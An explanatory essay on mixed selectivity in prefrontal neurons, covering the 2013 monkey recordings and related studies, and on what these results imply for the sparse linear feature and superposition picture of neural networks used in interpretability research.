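# Mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons and the expectation that neural networks factor into sparse linear features

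## Mixed selectivity and the sparse linear picture of neural networks

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on two or more aspects of a task at once. It might respond to a sound only while a particular rule applies, or it might respond to the sound and the rule separately and add the two effects. Neuroscientists first defined the property for cells in the frontal cortex of animals performing cognitive tasks, and the standard example is still the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and rule-following. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, now describe it as the emerging norm in many brain areas.

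The sparse linear picture comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain artificial neural networks by analyzing their internals. According to this picture, a network's activity at any moment is a sum of a few features from a very long list. Each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activity patterns and a meaning that a person can state. Understanding a network would then mostly mean compiling the list.

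Brain cells whose response to a combination differs from the sum of their responses to its parts seem to conflict with the sparse linear picture of neural networks. How much they conflict depends on exactly what the cells do and what the picture claims.

### Neurons, firing rates and readouts

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses. Its firing rate is the number of pulses per second, which experimenters usually average over many repeats of the same situation. The counterpart in an artificial network is a unit's activation, a single number. If an experimenter records 100 neurons at once, their firing rates form a list of 100 numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A *direction* in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. Moving along it raises some rates and lowers others in fixed proportion.

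Suppose an animal hears a high or low tone while one of two rules applies. Under rule 1 it should press a lever for the high tone and hold still for the low one. Under rule 2 it should do the reverse. Tone and rule are the *task variables*, the aspects of the experiment that can vary, and their four combinations are the *conditions*. Let a be +1 for the high tone and −1 for the low tone, and let b be +1 for rule 1 and −1 for rule 2. The animal should press when a and b have the same sign, that is, when ab = +1.

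A *linear readout* multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, use it as a conservative measure of what a population of neurons makes available to the rest of the brain, since a single unit of an artificial network can compute it. Information can be present without being available in this sense. Their example is the retina, which holds all the information an animal needs to recognise what it sees, though only elaborate circuits can extract it.

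One reason for a brain to mix variables is that the same cells can then serve several tasks. Fusi and colleagues note that training a monkey on a demanding task engages around 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell could serve only one purpose, the monkey would run out of prefrontal cells after two or three tasks.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

One formula covers a neuron's average response in all four conditions:

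response = m + p·a + q·b + g·ab

Four averages determine four coefficients, so the formula always fits exactly. The offset m is the neuron's mean rate over all conditions, and p and q give the separate effects of tone and rule. The *interaction term*, g·ab, is what remains of the response after subtracting the other terms.

A neuron has *pure selectivity* if g is zero and exactly one of p and q is nonzero, so that its average response depends on one variable. It has *linear mixed selectivity* if p and q are both nonzero and g is zero, so that its response is a sum of separate responses to the two variables. It has *nonlinear mixed selectivity* if g is nonzero, regardless of p and q. Experimenters commonly test for this with an analysis of variance, which separates main effects from interactions, and *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines the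 term this way.

These labels depend on the choice of variables. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. An experimenter who works with size and probability will call it mixed, but one who works with the value of the action may call it pure. Similarly, in the lever task, a neuron with p = q = 0 and a large g looks entirely nonlinear in terms of tone and rule. If the same four conditions are described by tone and correct action, the neuron is purely selective for the action, and the rule is the interaction between tone and action.

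The arrangement of the four activity patterns in space stays the same under any such relabelling. That arrangement decides what a readout can do.

### Four conditions, sixteen ways to divide them

Here are invented firing rates for three neurons in the lever task. Neuron 1 responds only to tone (10 + 4a) and neuron 2 only to rule (10 + 4b). Neuron 3 has two versions, one that mixes tone and rule linearly (10 + 2a + 2b) and one that adds an interaction term (10 + 2a + 2b + 3ab).

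| Tone | Rule | Correct action | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3, linear | Neuron 3, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 1 | press | 14 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| high | 2 | hold | 14 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| low | 1 | hold | 6 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| low | 2 | press | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

In the linear version, the rate of neuron 3 always equals the average of the other two, so the four points lie in one plane in the three-dimensional space. They form a parallelogram. The two "press" patterns, (14, 14, 14) and (6, 6, 6), add up to (20, 20, 20), as do the two "hold" patterns, so the diagonals cross at their midpoints.

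No linear readout can tell "press" from "hold". It would have to give both press patterns a weighted total of neural activity above the threshold and both hold patterns a total below it, so the two press totals would add up to more than the two hold totals. But each neuron's summed activity over the two press patterns equals its summed activity over the two hold patterns, so the totals must add up to the same amount whatever the weights are.

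A *dichotomy* divides the conditions into two groups, one labeled "yes" and the other "no", so four conditions have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 dichotomies. A linear readout can implement 14 of them. Two of these put every condition in the same group, which takes only an extreme threshold. Eight separate one condition from the other three, which is always possible because a straight cut can slice off any one corner of a parallelogram. Four divide the conditions by tone or by rule. The two dichotomies that a linear readout cannot implement are press against hold and its reverse, which are exclusive-or and its complement.

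With the nonlinear version of neuron 3, subtracting half the rate of neuron 1 and half the rate of neuron 2 from neuron 3's rate gives +3, −3, −3 and +3 in the four conditions, so a threshold at zero separates press from hold. The four points no longer lie in a plane but form the corners of a tetrahedron, so a readout with three weights and a threshold can produce either response in each condition, which covers all 16 dichotomies. Fusi and colleagues make the same argument with loudness and visual contrast as the two variables, and add that the number of dichotomies a linear readout can implement grows exponentially with the dimensionality of its inputs.

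*Dimensionality* here means the number of independent axes needed to place all the condition patterns. The parallelogram has two and the tetrahedron three, or three and four if the offset counts as an axis. The gap widens quickly for larger tasks. With two variables of k values each, there are k² conditions, but pure selectivity yields at most 2k − 1 dimensions, counting the offset. For ten values each, that is 19 dimensions for 100 conditions. Linear mixing has the same ceiling, since adding up responses to single variables creates no new kind of response.

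For a whole population, m, p, q and g each become a list with one entry per neuron, so p, q and g are now directions. The four patterns form a tetrahedron only if g points out of the plane that p and q span, and it may not, even when every neuron is nonlinear. For example, if all neurons fire at 20 pulses per second for the high tone under rule 1 and stay silent otherwise, each has m = p = q = g = 5, so the three directions coincide and the four patterns lie on a line. More generally, Kaufman and colleagues point out that adding neurons does not help without diversity among them. Replacing the identical neurons with four specialists, one for each condition, restores the tetrahedron.

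Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) brought nonlinear mixed selectivity to prominence with the prefrontal recordings they reported in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* compared prefrontal and parietal cortex and found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both, though more in prefrontal.

### Features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

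Interpretability researchers would also have liked each neuron to represent one thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that some units in image networks do respond to one recognisable property, such as a curve at a certain angle, but that this seems rare in large language models. Their paper, mostly the work of the AI company Anthropic, is the starting point of the sparse linear picture in its present form. The idea that directions carry meaning is older and was already familiar from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

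Elhage and colleagues use the word *feature* for properties of the input such as redness, a dog's snout or the grammatical number of a noun, and they admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. In what they call a linear representation, each feature has a direction W, and the network's activity is

activity = x₁·W₁ + x₂·W₂ + x₃·W₃ + …

where each x is the strength of one feature in the current input. The standard wording of the hypothesis is this additive one. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), for example, has it that networks encode information as a sum of "feature vectors".

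A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. To find out whether networks do this, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones to compress 20 feature values into a layer with five dimensions and then reconstruct all 20. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The features differed in importance, meaning how heavily training penalized errors on them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a rectifier at its output (an operation that turns negative numbers into zero) did the same when the features were always active. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing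 in exactly opposite directions.

One axis can carry such a pair as x₁ − x₂. A rectifier on the positive side recovers x₁, and another on the negative side recovers x₂. The recovery is exact when only one feature is active, but when both are, they partly cancel and the network makes an error. If each feature is active independently in one input out of twenty, both are active in only one input out of 400, so the axis can represent two features instead of one with few errors. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks.

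If superposition occurs in large networks, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated features, and researchers need to look for directions that they don't know in advance. One way to search for them is to learn a *sparse dictionary* from recorded activity, which is a set of directions, usually many more than there are neurons, constrained so that only a few combine to rebuild any one pattern. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reproduce activity patterns after passing them through a wide layer in which most units must stay at zero.

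The method predates the theory of superposition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) credits a group led by Murphy with applying a sparse dictionary to word vectors in 2012. Sparse and conventional word vectors predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but in a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, precision was 92% for the sparse vectors and 46% for the conventional ones.

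Such successes can lead researchers to claim more than the evidence supports. In the August 2024 post *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, separates claims that researchers tend to conflate. Smith uses *atom* for a direction in activity space and *feature* for the concept it may stand for, so that the terms don't assume the two match. The *weak linear representation hypothesis* is that atoms represent some or many of the features a network uses. The strong version is that they represent all or the vast majority of them. The monosemanticity assumption is a further claim that each atom stands for something a person can understand in isolation.

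Neither the strong version nor the monosemanticity assumption implies the other. For example, a network might compute entirely with atoms, some of which track an internal quantity, such as a counter in a repeated procedure, that corresponds to nothing in the input. Together they form the *strong feature hypothesis*, the claim that all of a network's computation can be described by atoms, each with one understandable meaning. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative. The difference matters in practice because one proposal for making AI safe is to list every feature in a network and check each for danger, and the list can be complete only if the strong hypothesis holds.

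### Neurons and directions

Whether mixed selectivity is evidence against the strong hypothesis depends on the difference between a neuron and a direction in activity space, and on the difference between a variable that a readout can recover and one that adds its own fixed contribution to the activity.

Smith's hypotheses concern directions, which may run across thousands of neurons, so linear mixing is not an objection to them. Suppose two neurons have rates 10 + 3a + 3b and 10 + 3a − 3b. An experimenter who looked at only one of them could not tell tone from rule. But their sum is 20 + 6a and their difference is 6b, so each variable has its own direction even though both neurons are mixed. Kaufman and colleagues observe that such populations generalise much like what machine-learning researchers call disentangled representations, because the direction for pitch is the same in every context.

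In some layers of artificial networks, the individual neurons have no special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a word embedding, apply its inverse in the weights that follow, and get a network that behaves identically but has different axes. Applying a rectifier or similar function to each unit removes this freedom and makes the neurons' own axes special. Biological neurons have firing thresholds, so their axes are probably special too. Even when the axes are special, features need not line up with individual neurons.

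Changing the axes cannot remove an interaction term. One can choose weights that cancel it from a particular weighted sum, as the axes for tone and rule do. But the population still moves along g whenever ab changes sign, so in any system of axes at least one coordinate must change.

### Readout and addition

In the table's example with the nonlinear neuron 3, a readout can recover the tone from neuron 1 alone and the rule from neuron 2 alone. A linear probe (a readout trained to report some property from a network's activity), which is the test interpretability researchers apply most often, would therefore recover both variables perfectly. But the activity is not the sum of a tone direction and a rule direction. Changing the tone from low to high changes the three rates by (8, 0, 10) under rule 1 and by (8, 0, −2) under rule 2, so no single "high tone" vector works in both cases. Linear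 readability is thus a weaker property than being a sum of separate variable directions, and nonlinearly mixed activity can be readable without being such a sum.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-models paper, gave a related definition of linear representation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). It has two criteria: combining features means adding their vectors, and making a feature more intense means scaling its vector. He considered adding readability as a third criterion but was not confident that it belonged in the definition.

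Lucius Bushnaq's post *The features a model thinks in* describes a second way that features can be linearly readable without adding up to the network's activity. Suppose a network has directions for 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the network look up facts about elephants and read the elephant direction. Others work out whether an animal might trigger an allergy and read the furriness direction. All 1,050 features are linearly readable. The activity can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, but a sum over both is twice too large. Several commenters objected that the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is just a customary bundle of them. Bushnaq replied that a description in attributes alone turns every elephant fact into a tangle of 50 connections, so it misses something the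 network uses as a unit. This reply is stronger if the dictionary is meant to explain the network's computation than if it is only meant to reconstruct the activity.

High dimensionality also makes variables easy to read out. When four patterns form a tetrahedron, some direction separates the two groups in every possible division, including divisions with no obvious name. Eight conditions in an equally general arrangement can be split into two non-empty groups in 127 ways, and a linear probe succeeds on all of them, noise aside. A successful probe in such a population is therefore poor evidence that the variable has a special place in the code.

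Klindt and colleagues tested addition directly. They fed a trained image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both, and asked whether the first two activity patterns added up to the third. Across ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline (p below 0.00001), while adding the raw pixels gave no such match (p about 0.88). They call this additivity "superposition", following a 1990 definition by Smolensky that differs from the toy-model use of the word. The test is informative, but it only measures whether patterns point in similar directions, so it could miss a modest interaction term, which is all that exclusive-or needs if noise is low. The objects in these pictures also keep their identities when shown together, whereas in the lever task the rule reverses what the tone requires.

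A defender of the strong hypothesis can respond by treating "correct action" as a feature in its own right, with g as its direction. Elhage and colleagues allow features to be nonlinear functions of the input, and say that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The activity is then a sum of three terms, one each for tone, rule and action, and the interaction becomes an ordinary, interpretable atom.

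This seems entirely fair in the lever task, but it becomes less practical as the number of variables grows. Ten two-valued variables have ten separate directions and up to 1,013 possible interaction terms, few of which would have a meaning as plain as "press the lever". The weak hypothesis is compatible with any number of interaction terms, but the strong one is hard to defend if a network uses many that no person can interpret. The strong hypothesis also loses much of its appeal if its dictionary must list combinations one by one, a worry Smith raises with the example of coloured shapes.

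## Monkeys remembering two objects: the 2013 prefrontal recordings

The size of a dictionary that lists combinations one by one depends on how many combinations a population of neurons distinguishes. Rigotti and colleagues measured this in 2013 with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Two of his co-authors, Melissa Warden and Earl Miller, had made the recordings for a 2010 study of memory. The team treated 237 of the cells as a single population and tested what a linear readout could extract from it.

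### The task and its 24 conditions

Each trial began when the monkey grasped a bar and fixed its gaze on the centre of a screen. An object appeared, followed by a brief delay, a different object and another delay. The monkey had to remember both objects and their order.

The monkeys alternated between two memory tasks in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition task, two objects appeared one after the other, and the monkey had to release the bar if they matched the remembered sequence and otherwise keep holding it until a matching sequence appeared. In the recall task, three objects appeared together, and the monkey had to look at the two it had seen, in their original order.

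The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with two tasks there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. During the first delay the second object had not yet appeared, so there were only eight conditions. The main analyses stop at the end of the second delay, before the monkey saw the test or responded.

Many of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One fired when object C came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another fired mostly when object A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only after C. Adding separate responses to the first object, the second object and the task cannot reproduce the second neuron's firing.

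If every neuron had pure or linear mixed selectivity, the 24 average patterns would need at most eight axes, counting the common offset. The other 16 possible axes all belong to interaction terms:

| Part of the response | Axes |
|---|---|
| Common offset | 1 |
| First object | 3 |
| Second object | 3 |
| Task | 1 |
| First object combined with task | 3 |
| Second object combined with task | 3 |
| First object combined with second object | 5 |
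| All three combined | 5 |

The fives arise because the 12 ordered pairs of objects can span 12 axes, and the offset and the separate object effects account for seven of them, leaving five.

### Decoding a variable that no neuron prefers

Experimenters usually call a neuron selective for the task if its average firing rate differs between recall and recognition trials. In The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life*, the neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano remembers learning early in her career to count the neurons that responded to a cue and ignore the rest.

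A cell's firing rate can depend on the task for every pair of objects even when its average rate is the same in both tasks. Each task includes 12 pairs, and a cell might fire more in recall for some and more in recognition for others. Rigotti and colleagues asked how accurately a decoder could identify the task from the population if every cell were like this. They added noise to each neuron's recorded responses to make its two task averages equal, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. Then they trained a decoder on some trials and tested it on others.

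The 2013 study kept every neuron and removed the selectivity from each by equalizing the averages. Padilla-Coreano instead describes the analysis as removing the selective neurons and decoding from the rest. That would be a less strict test, because the remaining neurons could still have preferences too weak to reach statistical significance, and many weak preferences together make a good decoder. Equalizing the averages removes the weak preferences as well.

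With the original responses, decoding accuracy peaked close to 100% for the task, the first object and the second object. After the alteration, the decoder could still recover all three. For the task, accuracy started at chance, rose as the monkey saw more objects, and approached that of the unaltered population late in the trial. It also rose with the number of neurons. Subtracting the whole linear component of each cell's response instead gave similar results.

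Simple arithmetic explains why accuracy should start at chance. If each neuron's average is the same in both tasks, then so is the average of any weighted sum of neurons. A linear readout therefore cannot put all the recall conditions above its threshold and all the recognition conditions below it. But it can come close when there are many conditions. Suppose the weighted sum is 0 in all 12 recognition conditions, 1 in eleven of the recall conditions and −11 in the twelfth. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold at one half classifies 23 of the 24 conditions correctly. With four conditions per task, as in the first delay, the best possible score is seven out of eight. Before any object has appeared there is one condition per task, and the readout can only guess. (A decoder that first identifies the exact condition and then looks up the task does not face this limit once there are objects to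 identify.)

The unaltered and altered data matter equally for the sparse linear picture. In the unaltered population, all three variables can be decoded with nearly perfect accuracy, much as the weak linear representation hypothesis predicts. The altered data show that the interaction terms carry the same information a second time, in a form that a search for cells or directions with a consistent preference would miss.

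### From counting dichotomies to dimensionality

The second analysis estimates how many axes the 24 patterns occupy. Averaging the trials in each condition and counting the axes the averages span would not give a reliable estimate, because averages over a limited number of trials still contain noise, which shifts each point in its own random direction. In a space with 237 axes, 24 such points will almost always span the maximum number of axes, even if every neuron has pure selectivity.

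Rigotti and colleagues instead counted dichotomies. For each dichotomy tested, they trained a linear readout to give the same output on all trials of a condition, then tested it on held-out trials. Noise differs from one set of trials to the next, so fitting it does not help on the held-out trials. For 24 conditions there are 2²⁴ dichotomies, or about 16.8 million. They estimated the number N of these that a readout could implement and defined the dimensionality as d = log₂N.

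The idea behind the formula is that if the patterns span d axes, counting the offset, then d of the conditions have independent patterns. A readout can label those d conditions in every possible way, so it can implement at least 2^d dichotomies.

The estimated dimensionality of the recorded cells' activity reached its maximum in both delays, 8 in the first and 24 in the second. The authors ran the same analysis on simulated neurons with pure selectivity and as much noise as the real ones, and the estimate for the second delay stayed below 8. This difference means that a linear readout of the recorded cells could implement more than 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many dichotomies. The authors concluded that such a readout could perform any task requiring a yes-or-no choice based on the 24 conditions, and they trained a simulated neuron on the recorded activity to do a task that the monkeys had never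 learned.

The high dimensionality estimated from the recordings also counts against the idea that all the important mixing happens in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can combine signals nonlinearly before the cell fires, so if they did all the important mixing, the population's firing rates could be low-dimensional without any loss to the animal. The researchers do not exclude an important role for dendrites, however.

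### How far to trust the number 24

The formula's estimate can be too high or too low, but without noise it can only be too high. For example, the parallelogram in the lever task needs three axes, counting the offset, but it allows 14 dichotomies, so the formula gives log₂14, or about 3.8.

The first delay gives a larger example. A population with pure selectivity needs five axes for the eight conditions, counting the offset. For each task, the readout assigns "yes" to some set of the four objects. Changing the task only adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum, so one of the two sets must contain the other. Each object is then in both sets, only the larger one, or neither, which gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. Either task may have the larger set, which doubles the count to 162, but this counts the 16 arrangements with identical sets twice. A noise-free readout can therefore implement 162 − 16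 = 146 of the 256 dichotomies, and the formula gives 7.2 for a population with five axes.

The overestimate can be larger still when the points have no special arrangement. According to a result known as Cover's function counting theorem, a linear readout can implement

2 × [C(c−1, 0) + C(c−1, 1) + … + C(c−1, d−1)]

dichotomies of c points in general position that span d axes, counting the offset, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 24 points and 12 axes, this is exactly half of all dichotomies. Half of 2²⁴ is 2²³, so the formula would report 23 dimensions for a population that has 12.

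Noise has the opposite effect, because it makes dichotomies fail when only a small gap separates the two groups. This probably partly explains why the estimate for the simulated cells was low. An ideal population with pure selectivity could implement at least 288 dichotomies of the 24 conditions even if the readout used only one of the two objects at a time. Since log₂288 is above 8, either the noise or the method of estimating the count must have lowered the figure.

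A dimensionality estimate of 24, the maximum, is safer than an estimate of 23. A readout can implement all 2²⁴ dichotomies of 24 points only if the points are independent, so a true count of 2²⁴ requires 24 axes, while an estimate of 23 could come from anything between 12 and 23 axes. The comparison with the simulated cells is also safe, because both populations went through the same procedure with matching noise, and the recorded cells supported far more dichotomies, which is the quantity that matters to a downstream neuron.

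The population behind these curves is partly artificial. To study more than the 237 real neurons, the researchers made new ones by relabelling the objects. For example, they took a real neuron's responses to A, B, C and D and assigned them to the trials with B, D, A and C. Four objects can be ordered in 24 ways, so each real neuron can provide up to 24 versions, including the original.

Relabelling the objects cannot create an interaction term, because a sum of separate responses is still such a sum under new labels. But it can spread existing interactions over more axes. Ten identical cells that fire only for A followed by B in the recall task would together provide one axis. Their relabelled versions would include a cell for each of the 12 ordered pairs, and so provide 12 axes. The paper reports a check that relabelling did not add artificial dimensions to the data, and the estimate of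 24 dimensions for the enlarged population depends on that check. It also depends on the assumption that the four objects are interchangeable, so that a cell is as likely to prefer A as D.

Rigotti and colleagues also pooled neurons that were not recorded at the same time, building each population pattern from the responses of different cells on different trials of the same condition. Pooling discards any fluctuation that the cells share on a given trial. If changes in a monkey's alertness shift many cells together along an axis that a readout uses, the real population is harder to read than the pooled one. Rigotti and colleagues found that ignoring such correlations made no appreciable difference to decoding accuracy, although decoding a single variable is easier than implementing an arbitrary division of 24 conditions. Nine years later, Kaufman and colleagues, whose review shares two authors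 with the 2013 paper, wrote that it was still unclear how best to design experiments and analyses that test for mixed selectivity.

The measured dimensionality cannot exceed the number of conditions. The estimate was 8 with eight conditions and 24 with 24. Because it reached the limit each time, the experiment doesn't show how high the dimensionality would go with 50 objects or ten tasks. It may keep rising with the number of conditions, or it may level off because the neurons mix their inputs in only a limited number of ways.

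### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

A population's activity can have many dimensions that the animal never uses, so the 2013 study compared correct trials with errors to look for a link with behaviour. The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task, so the comparison covers only the 12 conditions of the recall task. It uses 121 neurons with enough error trials, and the numbers of correct and error trials are within 4% of each other.

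In the middle of the second delay, the estimated dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Control analyses ruled out differences in average firing rate, in the variability of individual cells and in coding level (the fraction of conditions to which a neuron responds) as explanations for the drop.

When the monkeys made errors, they did not seem to have forgotten the objects. A decoder trained on correct trials identified each object as well on error trials as on correct ones, and the authors checked that this was not just because both scores were near the maximum.

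They then removed parts of each neuron's response to see which part was responsible for the fall in dimensionality on error trials. When they subtracted the linear component, dimensionality was still higher on correct trials than on error trials, but when they subtracted the nonlinear component, the two did not differ significantly. An analysis of the principal components (the axes along which activity varies most) gave a consistent result. They concluded that the interaction terms weaken on error trials while the separate responses to each object remain intact.

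The last comparison is less decisive than it looks, because subtracting the nonlinear component leaves activity that spans at most seven axes, counting the offset, across the 12 recall conditions. Both estimates drop, which leaves less room for a difference between them. The comparison without the linear component does not have this problem, and it points to the same conclusion.

The result is a correlation across groups of trials. Dimensionality is a property of many trials, so it cannot be computed for a single trial to predict whether the monkey will make an error. The fall in dimensionality does come before the response, since it was measured before the test objects appeared, but something else could cause both the fall and the error. For example, a lapse of attention might make the interaction terms noisier and separately lead the monkey to look at the wrong object.

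"The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks" suggests a similar explanation. It argues that neurons with strong nonlinear mixing are more sensitive to influences unrelated to the task, and that an animal has to keep these influences in check to mix the relevant signals consistently across trials. On this account, the variables that can still be decoded during errors have the more robust linear code.

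The intact memory for the objects also raises a problem for the idea that weak interactions cause the errors. To answer correctly in the recall task, the monkey needs to know which object came first and which came second, and both could still be decoded from the neural activity on error trials. Perhaps the circuits that turn this knowledge into eye movements need the combined signals, as the 2013 paper proposes. Or perhaps the error arises later, when the monkey matches its memory to the three objects on the screen. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to weaken only the interaction terms and see whether errors follow.

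The count also cannot show whether the average patterns moved into fewer dimensions or stayed where they were while the trial-to-trial scatter around them grew, because either change lowers it. The check on the variability of individual cells rules out the simplest version of the second possibility, but it would miss scatter shared by many cells, because the study pooled cells from different sessions.

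### Dense neurons and sparse directions

A population can reach the maximum dimensionality with each neuron firing in exactly one condition. Neuroscientists call such neurons grandmother cells, after an imaginary neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. If the recorded cells had been like this, each would have had an easily stated meaning, such as "A, then C, in recall".

Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out. They found that the activity was rather dense, with neurons responding to a sizeable share of the conditions, and that the most selective responses contributed little to the high dimensionality.

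This counts against one-neuron-per-condition coding, but the strong feature hypothesis is about directions. Dense neurons are compatible with very sparse atoms. Here are invented rates for three cells in four conditions:

| Condition | Cell X | Cell Y | Cell Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each cell fires in half of the conditions, so none responds to only one. But Y − X − Z is 20 in condition 2 and −20 in the other three, so a readout with those weights and a threshold at zero detects condition 2. Similar weights work for conditions 3 and 4, and X + Y + Z identifies condition 1. A dictionary with one atom for each row of the table rebuilds every pattern from a single atom.

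The same construction works on any set of averages. A dictionary with 24 atoms, each equal to the average pattern for one condition, would rebuild the monkeys' 24 average patterns perfectly using only one atom at a time, and a person could state what each atom means. So the fact that the averages span 24 dimensions cannot refute the strong hypothesis.

It doesn't support the hypothesis either, because the dictionary is just a lookup table. The dictionary has no entry for "C came first", although a decoder can read that from the population. It also scales poorly, since ten objects would take 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 atoms, compared with 24 for four.

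One could also describe the averages exactly with the eight axes for the offset and the separate variables, plus 16 for interactions. This description has atoms for the things an experimenter would name, but some of the interactions among all three variables have no obvious name, and most of the 24 atoms would be active at once. Measuring the averages more precisely can't distinguish between the two descriptions, because both fit them exactly. Testing how the neurons respond to objects or tasks outside the original set could, as could finding out what the downstream cells use.

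In the 2013 paper, only the error trials bear on whether the monkeys use the interaction terms. If they do, a dictionary that lists only objects and tasks omits something the animal's computation depends on, and the strong hypothesis would require atoms for the interactions as well. If the interaction terms are just a by-product that weakens whenever the animal is distracted, a short dictionary of objects and tasks might describe everything that matters for behaviour, even though it misses 16 of the 24 dimensions.

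The experiment also provides little evidence about superposition, because 237 neurons are enough for each of the 24 conditions to have its own direction, orthogonal to the others.

### More tasks, other regions

The 2013 experiment used two tasks, which give only one axis for task identity, since two points define a line. With three tasks, researchers can test whether some are more alike than others in the neural code. In *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) trained two macaques on three tasks and recorded from the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps direct gaze and attention.

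In two of the tasks, a cue indicated which of four locations the monkey should watch, and the monkey released a bar when that location brightened. The cue appeared either at the location, which draws attention automatically, or near the centre of the screen, which required the monkey to direct its attention deliberately. In the third task, the monkey remembered a location and moved its eyes there after a delay. Each animal performed all three tasks in every session, for 12 sessions in total.

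The researchers used demixed principal component analysis to split the population's activity into parts that depend on the task, the location and their combination, and to find the main axes of each. Task identity had two axes at right angles, one separating the attention tasks from the memory task and the other separating the two attention tasks from each other. The patterns for the two attention tasks were more similar to each other than to that for the memory task. There was also an axis for the interaction of task and location, so the best readout for location in one task is not the best in another.

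The two task axes fit the weak linear representation hypothesis well, since each has a meaning that is easy to state. Three tasks can produce at most two such axes, leaving out the offset, so the experiment shows that activity in the region differs between tasks but not how a code for task identity would scale to twenty tasks. The single interaction axis is evidence of nonlinear mixing, but it is far from the maximum dimensionality, since the 12 conditions (three tasks by four locations) leave room for six interaction axes.

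Some of what looks like task identity may reflect other differences between the tasks. The monkeys always did the memory task last, because they liked it and refused to return to the attention tasks afterwards. So the axis that separates memory from attention also separates the end of a session from its earlier parts, when the animals were less tired and had drunk less juice. The memory task also required an eye movement and did not display the four landmarks used in the attention tasks. Mouille and colleagues reduced slow drifts by subtracting each trial's activity before the cue, and they tracked some individual cells through whole sessions, but neither step removes the differences in what the monkeys saw and did.

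Most of the data are multi-unit activity, in which each electrode contact picks up spikes from several neighbouring neurons. A contact near one neuron that prefers a task and another that prefers a location will respond to both, so a site can look mixed when its neurons are not. But summing responses that have no interaction between task and location cannot create one, so the finding of nonlinear mixing is safer than a finding of linear mixing would be.

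A high-dimensional code can also become low-dimensional within a trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys saw two numbers in sequence and judged whether they were the same or different. Early in the trial, the prefrontal population encoded the precise numbers and their order. Later it encoded the decision in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen, and a decoder for the decision worked on pairs of numbers it had not been trained on. "Same" is a combination of the two numbers, much as "press" is a combination of tone and rule in the lever task, so at least one interaction has its own direction and a plain meaning. This is better evidence for the strong hypothesis than anything in the 2013 data. It also resembles the reduction in dimensionality that Bernardi, Benna and colleagues connect with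 generalising to new situations in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020).

The evidence from healthy people is less direct. In *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, 13 volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and scissors. In one task they pressed a button when a picture came from a different category than its neighbours, and in the other when the same picture appeared twice in a row. The analysis used only the blocks in which neither event occurred, so participants saw comparable blocks in both tasks and didn't need to press the button.

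If the effects of task and category added up, changing the task would shift the activity pattern by the same amount for every category. The researchers found moderate but significant departures from this, both in the ventral visual areas, which are important for recognising objects, and in dorsal areas towards the top of the brain. In the ventral areas, the task shifted or rotated the whole arrangement of category patterns but preserved the relative similarities between categories. In the dorsal areas, the task changed those similarities.

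A rotation is the milder problem for dictionary learning, because it preserves the relations among the categories and changes only the directions that represent them. Even so, the atom for "cat" in one task is a poor guide to the atom for "cat" in the other.

The study's regions of interest did not include the prefrontal cortex, so it extends the idea of nonlinear mixing to other parts of the human brain but does not test the 2013 result in people. The scanner measures blood flow in small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons. The researchers take their result to mean that cells with similar nonlinear mixing cluster together, since otherwise their effects would average out. But blood flow does not rise in exact proportion to neural activity. If it levels off at high activity, the measurements can show a small interaction even where the neurons' responses simply add.

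## Why neurons mix: random wiring, training and noise

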